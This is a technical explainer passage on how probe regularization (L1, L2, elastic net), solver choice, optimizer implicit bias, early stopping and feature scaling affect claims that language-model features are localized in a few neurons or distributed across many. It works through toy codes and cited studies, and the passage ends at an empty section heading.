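# How probe regularization shapes conclusions about localized and distributed features

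## What a probe measures, and what "localized" can mean

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether, and where, the network represents some property of its input. They keep the network frozen while they train the probe. Probing is a standard technique for studying language models, and researchers have applied it to grammatical properties such as number and tense, the language or topic of a text, and facts about people.

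A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token at every layer. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of any such vector, which is the usual meaning in this literature. A neuron may therefore be a coordinate of the hidden state, the vector that passes from layer to layer, or a unit inside a layer's feedforward block, also called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The hidden state has 768 coordinates in the base version of BERT, a much-studied language model from 2018.

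To probe for grammatical number, for example, a researcher collects a few thousand nouns in sentences, labels each one singular or plural, and records BERT's hidden state h for each noun at some layer. A linear probe, here a logistic regression, computes a weighted sum z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈ + b and turns it into a probability of "plural", 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts the weights to make the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. If the probe then classifies most new nouns correctly, number can be recovered from the hidden state with a weighted sum. The researcher might also rank the neurons by the size of their weights and conclude that the top ones are where the network represents number.

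The probe's training loss usually includes a penalty that grows with the size of the weights, and the penalty strength λ sets how much it counts. An L1 penalty tends to leave a few large weights and many zeros, an L2 penalty tends to share weight among correlated neurons, and an elastic net combines the two.

In their survey, Sajjad and colleagues note that the choice of regularizer directly affects a probe's weights and hence the ranking of neurons. They nonetheless interpret the few large weights of an L1 probe as evidence of a few specialized neurons, and the spread-out weights of an L2 probe as evidence of groups of neurons jointly responsible for a concept. Whether either interpretation is right depends first on what "localized" means.

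### Five claims behind one word

A statement such as "number is localized in 20 neurons" can express any of five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

"Localized" may mean that the 20 neurons are sufficient, so that a probe that sees only them predicts number about as well as a probe that sees the whole layer. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda et al., 2023) tested sufficiency with k-sparse probes, which may use at most k neurons, on more than 100 properties in seven language models. The accuracy of such a probe depends on both the choice of neurons and how well the classifier uses them. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) separated these factors by pairing two kinds of classifier with several rankings of the 768 hidden-state coordinates of multilingual BERT, across 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute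 and layer. In about half of the combinations, one classifier could beat the other even when it used a random or reversed ranking and the other used its own best-first ranking. High accuracy on the neurons that a method selects is therefore weak evidence that the method selected well.

The statement may instead mean that the probe's weights are concentrated on 20 neurons. Sufficiency does not imply concentration, because ten neurons may suffice to predict a property even when an L2 probe on the full layer spreads its weight over several hundred. The penalty also affects this claim most directly, since two probes with equal accuracy on the same activations can distribute their weights very differently.

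A stronger reading is uniqueness, meaning that no other set of 20 neurons would do as well. The natural comparison is a random-subset baseline, the accuracy of a probe retrained on 20 randomly chosen neurons. If the selected set reaches 95 percent and random sets reach 94, the selected neurons are sufficient, but there is little reason to call them "the number neurons".

Only an intervention can show that the network uses these neurons to produce its output, which is what readers often take localization to mean. Intervention results often differ from probe results. Antverg and Belinkov found that setting about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero left the model's predictions unchanged in most cases. Shifting neurons toward their average value for the opposite label had far more effect. They used this shift to compare neuron rankings, including one that uses no probe and orders neurons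 by the difference between their average values for each label. For Spanish number at layer 2, shifting 60 neurons from the probe-free ranking produced the right word with the wrong number in 35 percent of predictions. The linear probe's ranking reached 28 percent with 110 neurons.

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, observed a similar gap using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a short list of learned features. In the small model Pythia-70M, removing certain plural features from a plural subject noun made the model produce a singular verb. But only some of the features that marked plural nouns affected the verb when altered. A probe may well give weight to information that is present in the activations but has no effect on the verb.

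Lastly, the statement may imply that each of the 20 neurons is monosemantic, meaning that it responds only to number. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated properties. Gurnee and colleagues caution that the distinction depends on what one counts as a single property.

A neuron can satisfy the other four claims and still be polysemantic. Suppose one neuron takes the value 2 for a plural noun and 0 for a singular one, plus 1 if the noun begins with a capital letter, and no other neuron in the layer has any information about either property.

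| Noun | Number | Capital letter | Value of the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | singular | no | 0 |
| Dog | singular | yes | 1 |
| dogs | plural | no | 2 |
| Dogs | plural | yes | 3 |

A probe on this neuron alone separates singular from plural without error, with a threshold at 1.5. In a probe on all the neurons, only the weight on this one is useful, because the others add nothing, and no set of neurons without it does better than guessing. If later layers choose "are" over "is" whenever the value exceeds 1.5, the network also uses the neuron. But the neuron's value also changes with capital letters, so fixing it at 0 to force singular verbs also erases its information about capitals.

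The training data may hide this. If they include only lower-case nouns, the neuron takes the values 0 and 2 and appears to encode only grammatical number. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same problem for a probe meant to detect politicians. If the data contain only people's names, the probe cannot distinguish a neuron for politicians from a neuron for politics in general. If the non-politician examples are random tokens, it cannot distinguish a neuron for politicians from a neuron for people.

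### Distributed and redundant codes

A finding that a property involves many neurons is also ambiguous. The code may be distributed, meaning each neuron carries only part of the signal and accurate prediction requires many of them. It may instead be redundant, meaning many neurons each carry nearly the whole signal and any few of them are enough for accurate prediction.

In an imaginary distributed layer of 100 neurons, every neuron averages +0.2 for plural nouns and −0.2 for singular ones, with independent random noise of standard deviation 1. One neuron then classifies 58 percent of nouns correctly, ten together 74 percent, and all 100 about 98 percent. In a redundant layer of the same size, the neurons are copies that average +2 and −2 and share the same noise, also of standard deviation 1. One neuron classifies about 98 percent correctly, and the other 99 add nothing. In both layers,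 a probe on all 100 neurons has the same accuracy, and an L2 probe spreads its weights almost evenly. Retraining the probe on ten random neurons distinguishes the layers, because accuracy falls to 74 percent in the distributed layer but stays at about 98 percent in the redundant one.

Trained networks show both patterns. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) reports that many sufficiently large random subsets of a layer perform about as well as the whole layer on various tasks. In one version of the image classifier ResNet50, trained to resist adversarial inputs, a random tenth of the neurons was more than 90 percent similar to the full layer. The degree of redundancy varied considerably with the training method and the task, so the result may not hold for language models.

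For language models, Sajjad and colleagues cite work that judged 85 percent of the neurons in pre-trained models redundant. They also cite a comparison in which BERT needed up to 35 neurons to capture grammatical properties that fastText, an older method with one fixed vector per word, captured with two. The first finding concerns duplicated information, while the second suggests that each BERT neuron carries less of the information, although it does not rule out duplication as well. Their survey summarizes information as "distributed and redundantly present", but a small set of selected neurons means quite different things depending on whether information is distributed or redundant.

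### Superposition and the choice of neuron

Superposition is one proposed reason why single neurons are hard to interpret. A layer with 768 coordinates has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model may need to represent far more properties than that. Under superposition, the model represents these properties with overlapping directions. Reading one property then picks up some interference from others, which does little harm if the properties rarely occur together.

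Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, analyze the smallest case, in which one neuron stores two properties. The neuron's value is f₁ − f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are 1 if the corresponding property is present and 0 if it is absent. Each property is present independently with probability p. A decoder that reads a positive value as the first property and a negative value as the second is wrong only when both are present, which happens with probability p². It explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each property's variance, or about 95 percent when p is 0.05. The best linear decoder explains 50 percent, however rare the properties are. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a property that the network stores quite accurately.

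Superposition and a change of axes can both produce polysemantic neurons. If two properties each lie along a separate neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both properties. Shi and colleagues point out that the two directions remain perpendicular and that no information is lost. In Solinsky and Pakhomov's three-dimensional version, "singular" moves from (0, 1, 0) to (1.5, 7, 4), but the network's visible behaviour stays the same as long as no nonlinear operation intervenes.

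That proviso separates feedforward neurons from coordinates of the hidden state. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, so rotating the units would change the result. Researchers therefore say the units form a privileged basis. The hidden state is a running sum. Each block adds its output to it, and later blocks read from it, largely through matrix multiplication, so one could rotate it and adjust the matrices to compensate. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that, quirks of optimization aside, there is no reason to expect properties to line up with the hidden state's coordinates, and so no reason to expect sparsity there.

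Experiments on number agreement support the distinction. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for the components that make it continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". Circuits (sets of components that account for a behaviour) were about 100 times smaller when measured in MLP units than in coordinates of the MLP's output, which has the same axes as the hidden state. With a better method for scoring the units, about 200 of them came close to passing two tests. Replacing everything outside the circuit with average values should preserve the preference for the correct verb, and replacing the circuit in the same way should remove it. Both tests measure what the model uses, and the second result also makes it unlikely that backup copies elsewhere can take over.

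Hidden-state coordinates are not arbitrary, though. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each of a range of linguistic properties to the single hidden-state coordinate that correlated with it best in 12 language models, then repeated the matching after random rotations. The original axes gave higher correlations on average for every group of properties, but only by 0.018 for syntax to 0.054 for perceptual ratings of words. The best rotation they found did far better than the original axes in all 12 models.

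The same study fitted L2-penalized regressions and found the weights more concentrated on the original axes than on randomly rotated ones. Both sets of regressions used the same kind of penalty, so it cannot account for the difference. The original axes of the hidden state therefore have some real structure that a sparse probe can find, though much less than MLP units appear to have. De Varda and colleagues add that a privileged axis need not be monosemantic. Neuron counts from hidden states are also not comparable with counts from MLPs. Antverg and Belinkov ranked hidden-state coordinates, while Gurnee and colleagues probed MLP units.

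### Control tasks and selectivity

All five claims depend on the probe's accuracy reflecting the network's representation, but it may instead reflect what the probe learned from its own training data. Grammatical number is prone to this problem because an English noun's form nearly always determines its number. A probe that can recognize "dogs" from its vector can memorize the label "plural" for that word without relying on any general representation of plurality.

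*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces control tasks, which give every distinct word a random label and keep that label wherever the word occurs. For grammatical number, one would flip a coin for each noun form, so "dogs" might be labeled heads and "cats" tails. The labels follow no grammatical pattern, so a probe can do well only by memorizing words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

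Hewitt and Liang applied this to part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags, on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second can also memorize nearly all of the control task. Which layer appears to encode part of speech better also depends on whether one uses accuracy or selectivity. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

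Regularization can also affect selectivity. Limiting the rank of the linear probe's weight matrix to 10 raised its selectivity to 33.0 and lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points. An L2 penalty also improved selectivity at well-chosen strengths. Dropout, the most popular method at the time, randomly switches off inputs during training. It did not reliably make the probes with hidden layers more selective.

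Selectivity helps assess sufficiency but not the other claims, since a highly selective probe may still put its weight on one of many interchangeable sets of neurons or on neurons that the network does not use. But it can help reveal when a comparison between ranking methods is misleading. In Antverg and Belinkov's experiments, the classifier that was more accurate on small sets of neurons was also less selective, and its top-ranked neurons were generally less effective in interventions than those of the linear probe.

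### What depends on naming the right neurons

Researchers proposed practical uses for neuron rankings early on. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) suggested reducing bias by identifying the neurons responsible for attributes such as gender or race. Sajjad and colleagues describe work in which changing the values of a few neurons turned present-tense translations into past-tense ones. Auditing, monitoring and editing a model by neuron all assume that the right neurons have been identified, but what counts as right differs for each task.

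A monitor that reads a few neurons to flag, for example, likely hallucinations needs sufficiency, including on text unlike the probe's training data. It can work even if many other sets of neurons would work equally well. An auditor who concludes that a model no longer represents gender because its "gender neurons" are inactive needs uniqueness, since a redundant layer holds the same information elsewhere. Editing requires that the network use the neurons and, if the edit is to have no side effects, that they do nothing else. When Antverg and Belinkov shifted 50 neurons to change grammatical gender in Spanish, 49 percent of the model's predictions were wrong. In 37 percent, the model gave the right word in the wrong gender, as intended, but most of the other 12 percent were wrong in something other than gender.

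## How each penalty decides where the weight goes

A regularized probe's training loss is its prediction error, E(w), plus a penalty on its weights, w. An unregularized probe minimizes E(w) alone. For a logistic probe, E(w) is the sum of −log P(correct label) over the training examples, so it is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probability. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) lists the losses of the L1, L2 and elastic-net probes used to rank neurons in language models. In the table, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of absolute weights and ‖w‖₂² is the sum of squared weights.

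| Probe | Training loss | Equivalent prior belief about each weight |
|---|---|---|
| Unregularized | E(w) | flat: every value is equally plausible |
| L1 | E(w) + λ‖w‖₁ | Laplace: sharp peak at zero, long tails |
| L2 | E(w) + λ‖w‖₂² | Gaussian: rounded peak at zero, short tails |
| Elastic net | E(w) + λ₁‖w‖₁ + λ₂‖w‖₂² | mixed: sharp peak at zero, short tails |

The last column follows *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005). By Bayes' rule, the probability of the weights given the data is proportional to the probability of the data given the weights, times the prior probability of the weights. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, E(w) − log(prior). A Laplace prior, with density proportional to exp(−λ|w|) for each weight, adds λ‖w‖₁ to the sum. A Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1/(2λ) adds λ‖w‖₂². Training a penalized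 probe therefore finds the most probable weights given the data and the corresponding prior.

Suppose two neurons can share a total weight of 1. The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both have an L1 penalty of λ, so the Laplace prior makes them equally probable. Their L2 penalties are λ and 0.5λ, so the Gaussian prior makes the even split more probable. With 100 neurons, a single weight of 1 still has an L2 penalty of λ, but a hundred weights of 0.01 have a total penalty of only 0.01λ.

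The L1 penalty, unlike the L2 penalty, also depends on the choice of axes for the activation space. Rotating the axes changes the sum of absolute weights but not the sum of squared weights, so an L2 probe makes the same predictions whichever axes one uses. Using an L1 penalty on neuron weights builds in the assumption that the property lines up with individual neurons.

Only the L1 term produces exact zeros. Near zero, the slope of the squared penalty is 2λw, which vanishes as the weight shrinks, so even a slightly useful neuron keeps a small weight. The slope of the absolute penalty stays at λ however small the weight is, and a neuron that reduces the error by less than that gets no weight at all. Zou and Hastie give exact formulas for squared error and uncorrelated neurons. If a neuron's weight without any penalty is u, an L2 penalty changes it to u/(1 + λ₂). An L1 penalty moves it toward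 zero by λ₁/2 and sets it to zero if it would cross. The elastic net does both. With λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 1, unpenalized weights of 3 and 0.4 become:

| Probe | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Unregularized | 3 | 0.4 |
| L2 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| L1 | 2 | 0 |
| Elastic net | 1 | 0 |

Zou and Hastie call this the "naïve" elastic net because it shrinks the weights twice, and they multiply the result by 1 + λ₂ to compensate. The correction does not change how neurons rank by weight, since it multiplies every weight by the same number.

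Like Sajjad and colleagues, Fan and colleagues associate L1 with specialized neurons and L2 with groups of neurons. But each penalty itself makes the corresponding pattern more likely in the weights. The pattern reveals more about the network when the data strongly constrain the weights. When neurons are correlated, the data constrain the weights very little.

### Three toy codes

Three artificial layers show this precisely. In each, the probe has to predict a signal s with mean 0 and variance 1, such as +1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones. E is the probe's mean squared error over unlimited data, which keeps the algebra simple and rules out sampling noise. The probe explains a share R² = 1 − E of the signal's variance.

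Suppose ten neurons all equal s. If their weights add up to W, the probe predicts Ws and its error is (1 − W)². This error is the same however W is divided among the neurons, so the division depends only on the penalty.

The sum of squared weights equals W²/10 plus the sum of their squared deviations from W/10. It is smallest when the weights are all equal, so the L2 probe gives each neuron a tenth of the total. Minimizing (1 − W)² + λW²/10 gives W = 10/(10 + λ), so each weight is about 0.091 at λ = 1. The elastic net also divides the weight equally, because its L2 term breaks the tie.

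For an L1 probe, the penalty is λW however the total weight W is divided among the neurons, as long as no weight is negative. For λ below 2, the best total is W = 1 − λ/2, and every such division of it has the same loss, so the effective number of neurons can be anything from 1 to 10.

The result then depends on the solver, even though both solvers described here minimize the loss correctly. Coordinate descent, which optimizes one weight at a time, starts with the first neuron and gives it the full weight of 1 − λ/2. The remaining error is too small to justify a weight on any other neuron, so the probe uses only the neuron that came first in the file. Gradient descent from zero updates all ten weights by the same amount at every step, so it ends with ten equal weights.

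Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, shows that an L1 problem can have more than one solution even when no two variables are identical. On a dataset with five observations and ten variables, two algorithms solved the same problem at the same λ. One selected variables 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other selected only 1, 2 and 3. Tibshirani proves that all solutions to such a problem make the same predictions and have the same total absolute weight, so we can't use either to judge which selection is better.

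He also proves that the solution is unique with probability one if the variables have a continuous distribution. Exact ties should therefore be rare among real activations, though units that output exactly zero on many tokens do not meet this condition. Even when the L1 solution is unique, if ten neurons are near-copies, tiny differences in the training sample determine which copy gets the weight.

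**One exact carrier and 99 noisy neurons.** The first neuron equals s. Each of the other 99 equals s plus its own independent noise of variance 1. By symmetry, an L2 probe gives the noisy neurons a common weight b. If the carrier's weight is a, the loss is

(1 − a − 99b)² + 99b² + λ(a² + 99b²).

The first term is the part of the signal that the probe misses, and the second is the noise that it lets in. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives 1 − a − 99b = λa. Doing the same for b gives 1 − a − 99b = (1 + λ)b. Together these imply b = aλ/(1 + λ), and the carrier's share of the total weight is

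a/(a + 99b) = (1 + λ)/(1 + 100λ).

| λ | Carrier's share of the weight | Effective number of neurons | R² | Carrier's weight relative to a noisy neuron's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1.000 | noisy neurons have none |
| 0.01 | about 50% | 3.9 | 0.998 | 101 times |
| 1 | about 2% | 99 | 0.990 | 2 times |

The layer is the same in all three rows, and R² falls by only one percentage point. Spreading the weight lowers accuracy only slightly because the independent noise of 99 neurons largely averages out, and it greatly reduces the sum of squared weights. A researcher who used λ = 1 could therefore report an accurate probe and a "distributed" property even though one neuron carries the signal perfectly. The ranking of neurons is more robust than the concentration of weight, since the neuron that carries the signal still ranks first at λ = 1, with twice the weight of any other.

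An L1 probe puts all its weight on the carrier. For any total weight W, its loss is (1 − W)² + λW plus the noise from the other neurons, and that noise is zero only if those neurons have no weight. Minimizing the loss over W gives the carrier a weight of 1 − λ/2 for any λ between 0 and 2.

Removing the carrier leaves 99 neurons that each equal s plus independent noise. A probe on any k of them does best with equal weights b, and its error is (1 − kb)² + kb². The error is smallest at b = 1/(k + 1), where it equals 1/(k + 1) and R² = k/(k + 1). One neuron explains 50 percent of the variance, nine explain 90 percent and all 99 explain 99 percent. A sparser probe is less accurate here because each neuron adds an independent measurement of s.

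An L1 penalty does not make this probe sparse. For a given total weight, the L1 penalty is the same however the weight is divided among the 99 neurons, but the error is lowest when it is divided equally. As λ grows, all 99 weights shrink together and reach zero at λ = 2. In a finite sample, some would reach zero before others, but which ones did would depend on chance.

The three codes compare as follows.

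| Code | Effective number, L2 probe at λ = 1 | Effective number, L1 probe | R², best single neuron | R², one random neuron | R², nine random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies | 10 | 1 to 10, depending on the solver | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carrier and 99 noisy neurons | 99 | 1 | 1 | about 0.5 | about 0.9 |
| 99 noisy neurons | 99 | 99 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The L2 weights do not distinguish the layer with the carrier from the layer without it. The L1 weights do, but an L1 probe trained by coordinate descent selects a single neuron both when there are ten copies and when there is a unique carrier, so the number of selected neurons does not distinguish those two cases. Retraining probes on small subsets of neurons and comparing their accuracy distinguishes all three layers. A probe on any one of the ten copies is as accurate as a probe on its full layer. In the carrier's layer, only the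 carrier matches the full layer's accuracy, and no single noisy neuron comes close.

### Groups of correlated neurons

Real neurons are rarely identical, but they are often correlated. Fan and colleagues, for example, found that the neurons in the last layer of the models they studied were highly correlated and the hardest to interpret. Zou and Hastie use the term "grouping effect" for a method's tendency to give highly correlated variables nearly equal weights. They prove that any strictly convex penalty, which includes L2 and the elastic net, gives identical variables identical weights. For variables that are merely similar, they derive a bound. If two variables have correlation ρ and the elastic net gives them nonzero weights of the same sign, the difference between those weights, relative to the size of the target values, is at most

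(1/λ₂) √(2(1 − ρ)).

The bound assumes squared error and variables on the same scale. At λ₂ = 1, it is 0.14 for a correlation of 0.99 and 1 for a correlation of 0.5, and it grows as λ₂ shrinks. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* used an elastic net to avoid selecting only one neuron from each correlated group, and set both penalty strengths to 10⁻⁵. At λ₂ = 10⁻⁵, the bound is about 14,000 for a correlation of 0.99. The comparison is rough because that probe used a logistic loss, but it shows that using an elastic net does not guarantee that a probe groups correlated neurons.

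The L1 penalty has no grouping effect. Zou and Hastie simulated a target that depended on 15 of 40 variables. The 15 formed three groups of five near-copies, and the other 25 were noise. Over 50 simulated datasets, the lasso selected a median of 11 variables and the elastic net 16. The elastic net's median prediction error was also lower, at 34.5 against the lasso's 46.6.

The elastic net has an advantage over the lasso if the aim is to list every neuron that carries a property. Someone who wants a small set for a monitor may prefer the lasso's shorter list, since the other neurons in each correlated group add little. Neither list shows that the network itself uses the whole group.

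#### The limit set by the number of examples

Zou and Hastie also point out that the lasso selects at most as many variables as there are training examples. On n examples, each neuron gives a column of n activation values, and any n + 1 such columns are linearly dependent. If n + 1 neurons have nonzero weights, one can therefore adjust those weights together without changing the probe's predictions on the training examples. The adjustment can go in two opposite directions, at least one of which does not increase the sum of absolute weights and can be followed until some weight reaches zero. Repeating this leaves at most n nonzero weights.

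Tibshirani shows that the limit also holds for logistic loss when activations have a continuous distribution. An L1 probe trained on 500 labeled answers can select at most 500 units from an MLP layer with 10,000, so it would find the property in 5 percent of units or fewer however the network represents it. The limit matters for wide layers and for properties with few labeled examples, but not for a probe trained on several thousand nouns and BERT's 768 hidden-state coordinates.

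The lasso can select no more features than there are training samples, but L2 and elastic-net probes have no such limit. Zou and Hastie trained an elastic net on 38 leukaemia samples to distinguish two types of the disease by the activity of 7,129 genes. It selected 45 genes, seven more than the lasso could have, and classified all 34 test samples correctly. The result shows that the lasso's limit can matter in practice, but not that all 45 genes were necessary.

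### When an L1 probe selects the right neurons

In *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, Zhao and Yu (2006) assume that the target is a weighted sum of a few relevant variables plus noise. They prove that whether the lasso recovers the correct variables then depends almost entirely on one requirement, the irrepresentable condition. To check it for a probe, one predicts each irrelevant neuron's activations from those of the relevant neurons by ordinary regression, then adds up the coefficients, reversing the sign of each coefficient that belongs to a relevant neuron with a negative true weight. Every total must lie strictly between −1 and 1.

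If the condition holds with some margin, and λ grows at a suitable rate with the amount of data, the probability that the lasso selects exactly the right variables approaches 1. If the condition fails, the lasso may be unable to separate relevant from irrelevant variables, whatever the amount of data or the value of λ.

The L1 probe can fail even when no neuron is a near-copy of another. For example, the target could be x₁ + x₂, where the two relevant neurons are uncorrelated and have variance 1. A third neuron, irrelevant once the other two are known, equals 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂ plus enough noise to bring its variance to 1. Its correlation with each relevant neuron is only 0.6, but its coefficients add up to 1.2. One unit of weight on it replaces 0.6 units on each of the others, which reduces the penalized weight from 1.2 units to 1. As λ falls from a high value, this neuron is the first to receive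 weight, and the L1 probe doesn't select exactly the two relevant neurons at any positive λ. If the target were x₁ − x₂, the coefficients would cancel and the condition would hold.

Neurons that mix several useful signals are common in language models, so an L1 probe may well select a mixed neuron over purer ones. Meinshausen and Yu (2008), in *Lasso-Type Recovery of Sparse Representations for High-Dimensional Data*, likewise warn that high correlations between variables can easily violate the condition. The condition is also hard to check in a network, because doing so requires knowing the relevant neurons in advance. Here too, "relevant" has a purely statistical meaning, so a relevant neuron can be one that carries no signal but helps cancel noise in others.

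The condition concerns which variables the lasso selects, not how well it predicts. According to *Least angle and ℓ₁ penalized regression* (2008), a review of the lasso and related methods, the weights can approach their true values under much weaker requirements. But with the λ that gives the best predictions, the lasso can still select noise variables along with the true ones. The review therefore suggests using the lasso to produce a short list of variables, then choosing among them in a second step. For a probe, that step could be retraining on subsets of the list.

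*Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) proposes transforming the variables first so that they are uncorrelated. This satisfies the irrepresentable condition, provided that each relevant variable is processed before the irrelevant ones correlated with it. In the layer of ten copies, though, the first neuron processed would keep the whole signal and the other nine would become zero, so the processing order would decide which neuron the probe selects, much as the solver did before.

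### Training without a penalty

Even without a penalty, the weights depend on the training algorithm if several sets of weights minimize the error, or if none does. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) analyzes both situations.

With squared error and more neurons than examples, infinitely many sets of weights usually fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent that starts from zero converges to the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is also the limit of an L2 probe as λ approaches zero. On the ten copies, this set gives each neuron a weight of 0.1.

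A logistic probe has a different problem when the data are linearly separable, meaning that some weighted sum classifies every training example correctly. This is likely in wide layers with few examples. Doubling the weights of a perfect classifier makes its probabilities more extreme and lowers its training loss, so the weights keep growing and no finite values are best. Soudry and colleagues prove that under gradient descent the direction of the weights, meaning their relative sizes, approaches that of the L2 maximum-margin solution. This solution has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

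This happens because an example with score m on the correct side contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−m). As the weights grow, the examples closest to the decision boundary dominate the gradient and push the weights toward a direction that increases the smallest score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, compares this solution to the minimum-norm solution in regression, since in both cases the algorithm selects one of many predictors with no training error.

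#### How other optimizers differ

Other algorithms maximize the margin relative to a different measure of the weights' size. Suppose one neuron is +2 for every plural noun and −2 for every singular one, and another is +1 and −1. A probe with weights (a, b) then has a score of 2a + b on the correct side for every noun. The weights that maximize this score depend on what one holds fixed:

| Quantity held at 1 | Direction of the weights | First neuron's share | Effective number of neurons |
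|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares (L2) | (2, 1) | 67% | 1.8 |
| Sum of absolute weights (L1) | (1, 0) | 100% | 1 |
| Largest absolute weight (max-norm) | (1, 1) | 50% | 2 |

Gradient descent leads to the L2 solution. Soudry and colleagues note that coordinate descent with small enough steps leads to the L1 solution, so a probe trained without a penalty can still end up sparse. Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, can lead to the max-norm solution. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves this for a version that uses the whole dataset at every step. That version moves every weight by nearly the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient, and so spreads weight more evenly than L2 does.

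The result depends on details, such as batch size, that papers on probing may not report. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, trained linear classifiers on ten random points in 50 dimensions. Full-batch Adam converged to the max-norm solution, but Adam with one example per step converged to a different direction, closer to the L2 solution. They prove that this per-example version converges exactly to the L2 solution on one special family of datasets. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent keeps its L2 bias at any batch size.

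Adam's update rule also includes a small constant, ε, to avoid division by zero. Earlier analyses found that Adam ends at the max-norm solution without ε and at the L2 solution with it. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, reconcile these results for full-batch training. They show that with a small ε, the classifier first comes close to the max-norm solution and moves toward the L2 solution only much later.

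How much later depends on how the step size shrinks. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps, the updates start to resemble ordinary gradient descent after a time that grows with the square of log(1/ε). Reaching a fixed L2 margin larger than that of any max-norm solution takes a time that grows as a power of 1/ε. If the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t, the time to reach that margin grows exponentially. PyTorch's default ε is 10⁻⁸, so a probe trained for an ordinary number of steps may well stop before the L2 phase, although the exact times depend on the data.

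#### When training stops

Even plain gradient descent approaches its limit slowly on separable data. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance to the L2 direction typically shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Validation loss and validation error can also give different stopping points. In their experiment with an image classifier, validation error fell from 12.4 percent at epoch 50 to 8.9 percent at epoch 4,000, while validation loss more than doubled. Stopping at the lowest loss and stopping at the lowest error would give probes with different weights.

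Stopping training early also affects the weights on non-separable problems, even when the best weights are unique. In the toy layer with one exact carrier and 99 noisy neurons, the unpenalized optimum puts all the weight on the carrier. But when training starts from zero, all 100 neurons have the same initial gradient, because each has the same covariance with the signal. With a step size of 0.005, the first step gives every neuron a weight of 0.01, and the probe already explains 99 percent of the variance. The carrier then has 1 percent of the weight, and it takes nearly 7,000 steps to reach 50 percent because only a little noise is left to remove. Someone who stopped when accuracy levelled off would find an effective number of 100 neurons, even with no penalty.

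### Feature scaling

A penalty applies to the weights, and the weight a neuron needs depends on the scale of its activations. If its activations are divided by ten, its weight must be ten times as large to make the same contribution. Its L1 penalty is then ten times as large, and its L2 penalty is a hundred times as large.

Rescaling a neuron can reverse the conclusion from an L1 probe. Suppose the exact carrier equals 0.1s instead of s, and the 99 noisy neurons are unchanged. The carrier still determines the signal perfectly, but each unit of signal read from it now adds 10λ to the penalty. Without the carrier, the best weight for each noisy neuron is (1 − λ/2)/100, which leaves a fraction 0.01 + 0.495λ of the signal unexplained. The carrier gets weight only if twice this fraction exceeds 10λ, which requires λ below about 0.0022. At λ = 0.01, the L1 probe, which selected one neuron before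 the rescaling, gives the carrier exactly zero weight and spreads its weight evenly over the other 99, with an R² of 0.99. In the L2 probe at the same λ, the carrier's share of the weight falls from about 50 to 9 percent.

The usual remedy is to standardize the neurons by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Zou and Hastie assume standardized variables, and Zhao and Yu note that researchers usually scale them. Standardizing restores the carrier to its original scale and makes the L1 selection more reliable. In the original layer, predicting a noisy neuron from the carrier gives a coefficient of exactly 1, so the irrepresentable condition narrowly fails. In a finite sample, about half of these coefficients exceed 1 by chance, and the L1 probe will give some noisy neurons small weights. After standardizing, the coefficient is the correlation between the two neurons,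 about 0.71, and the condition holds.

Standardizing, however, gives a neuron that barely varies the same scale as one that varies a great deal, so the probe can use faint signals at a smaller penalty. The later layers of the network still receive the original values and may hardly respond to a neuron that varies so little. Ranking neurons by their weights on raw activations can also mislead, since a weight may be large partly because the neuron's values are small. Multiplying each weight by the neuron's standard deviation gives the typical size of its contribution to the probe's output, which is easier to compare across neurons.

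### Solvers and exact zeros

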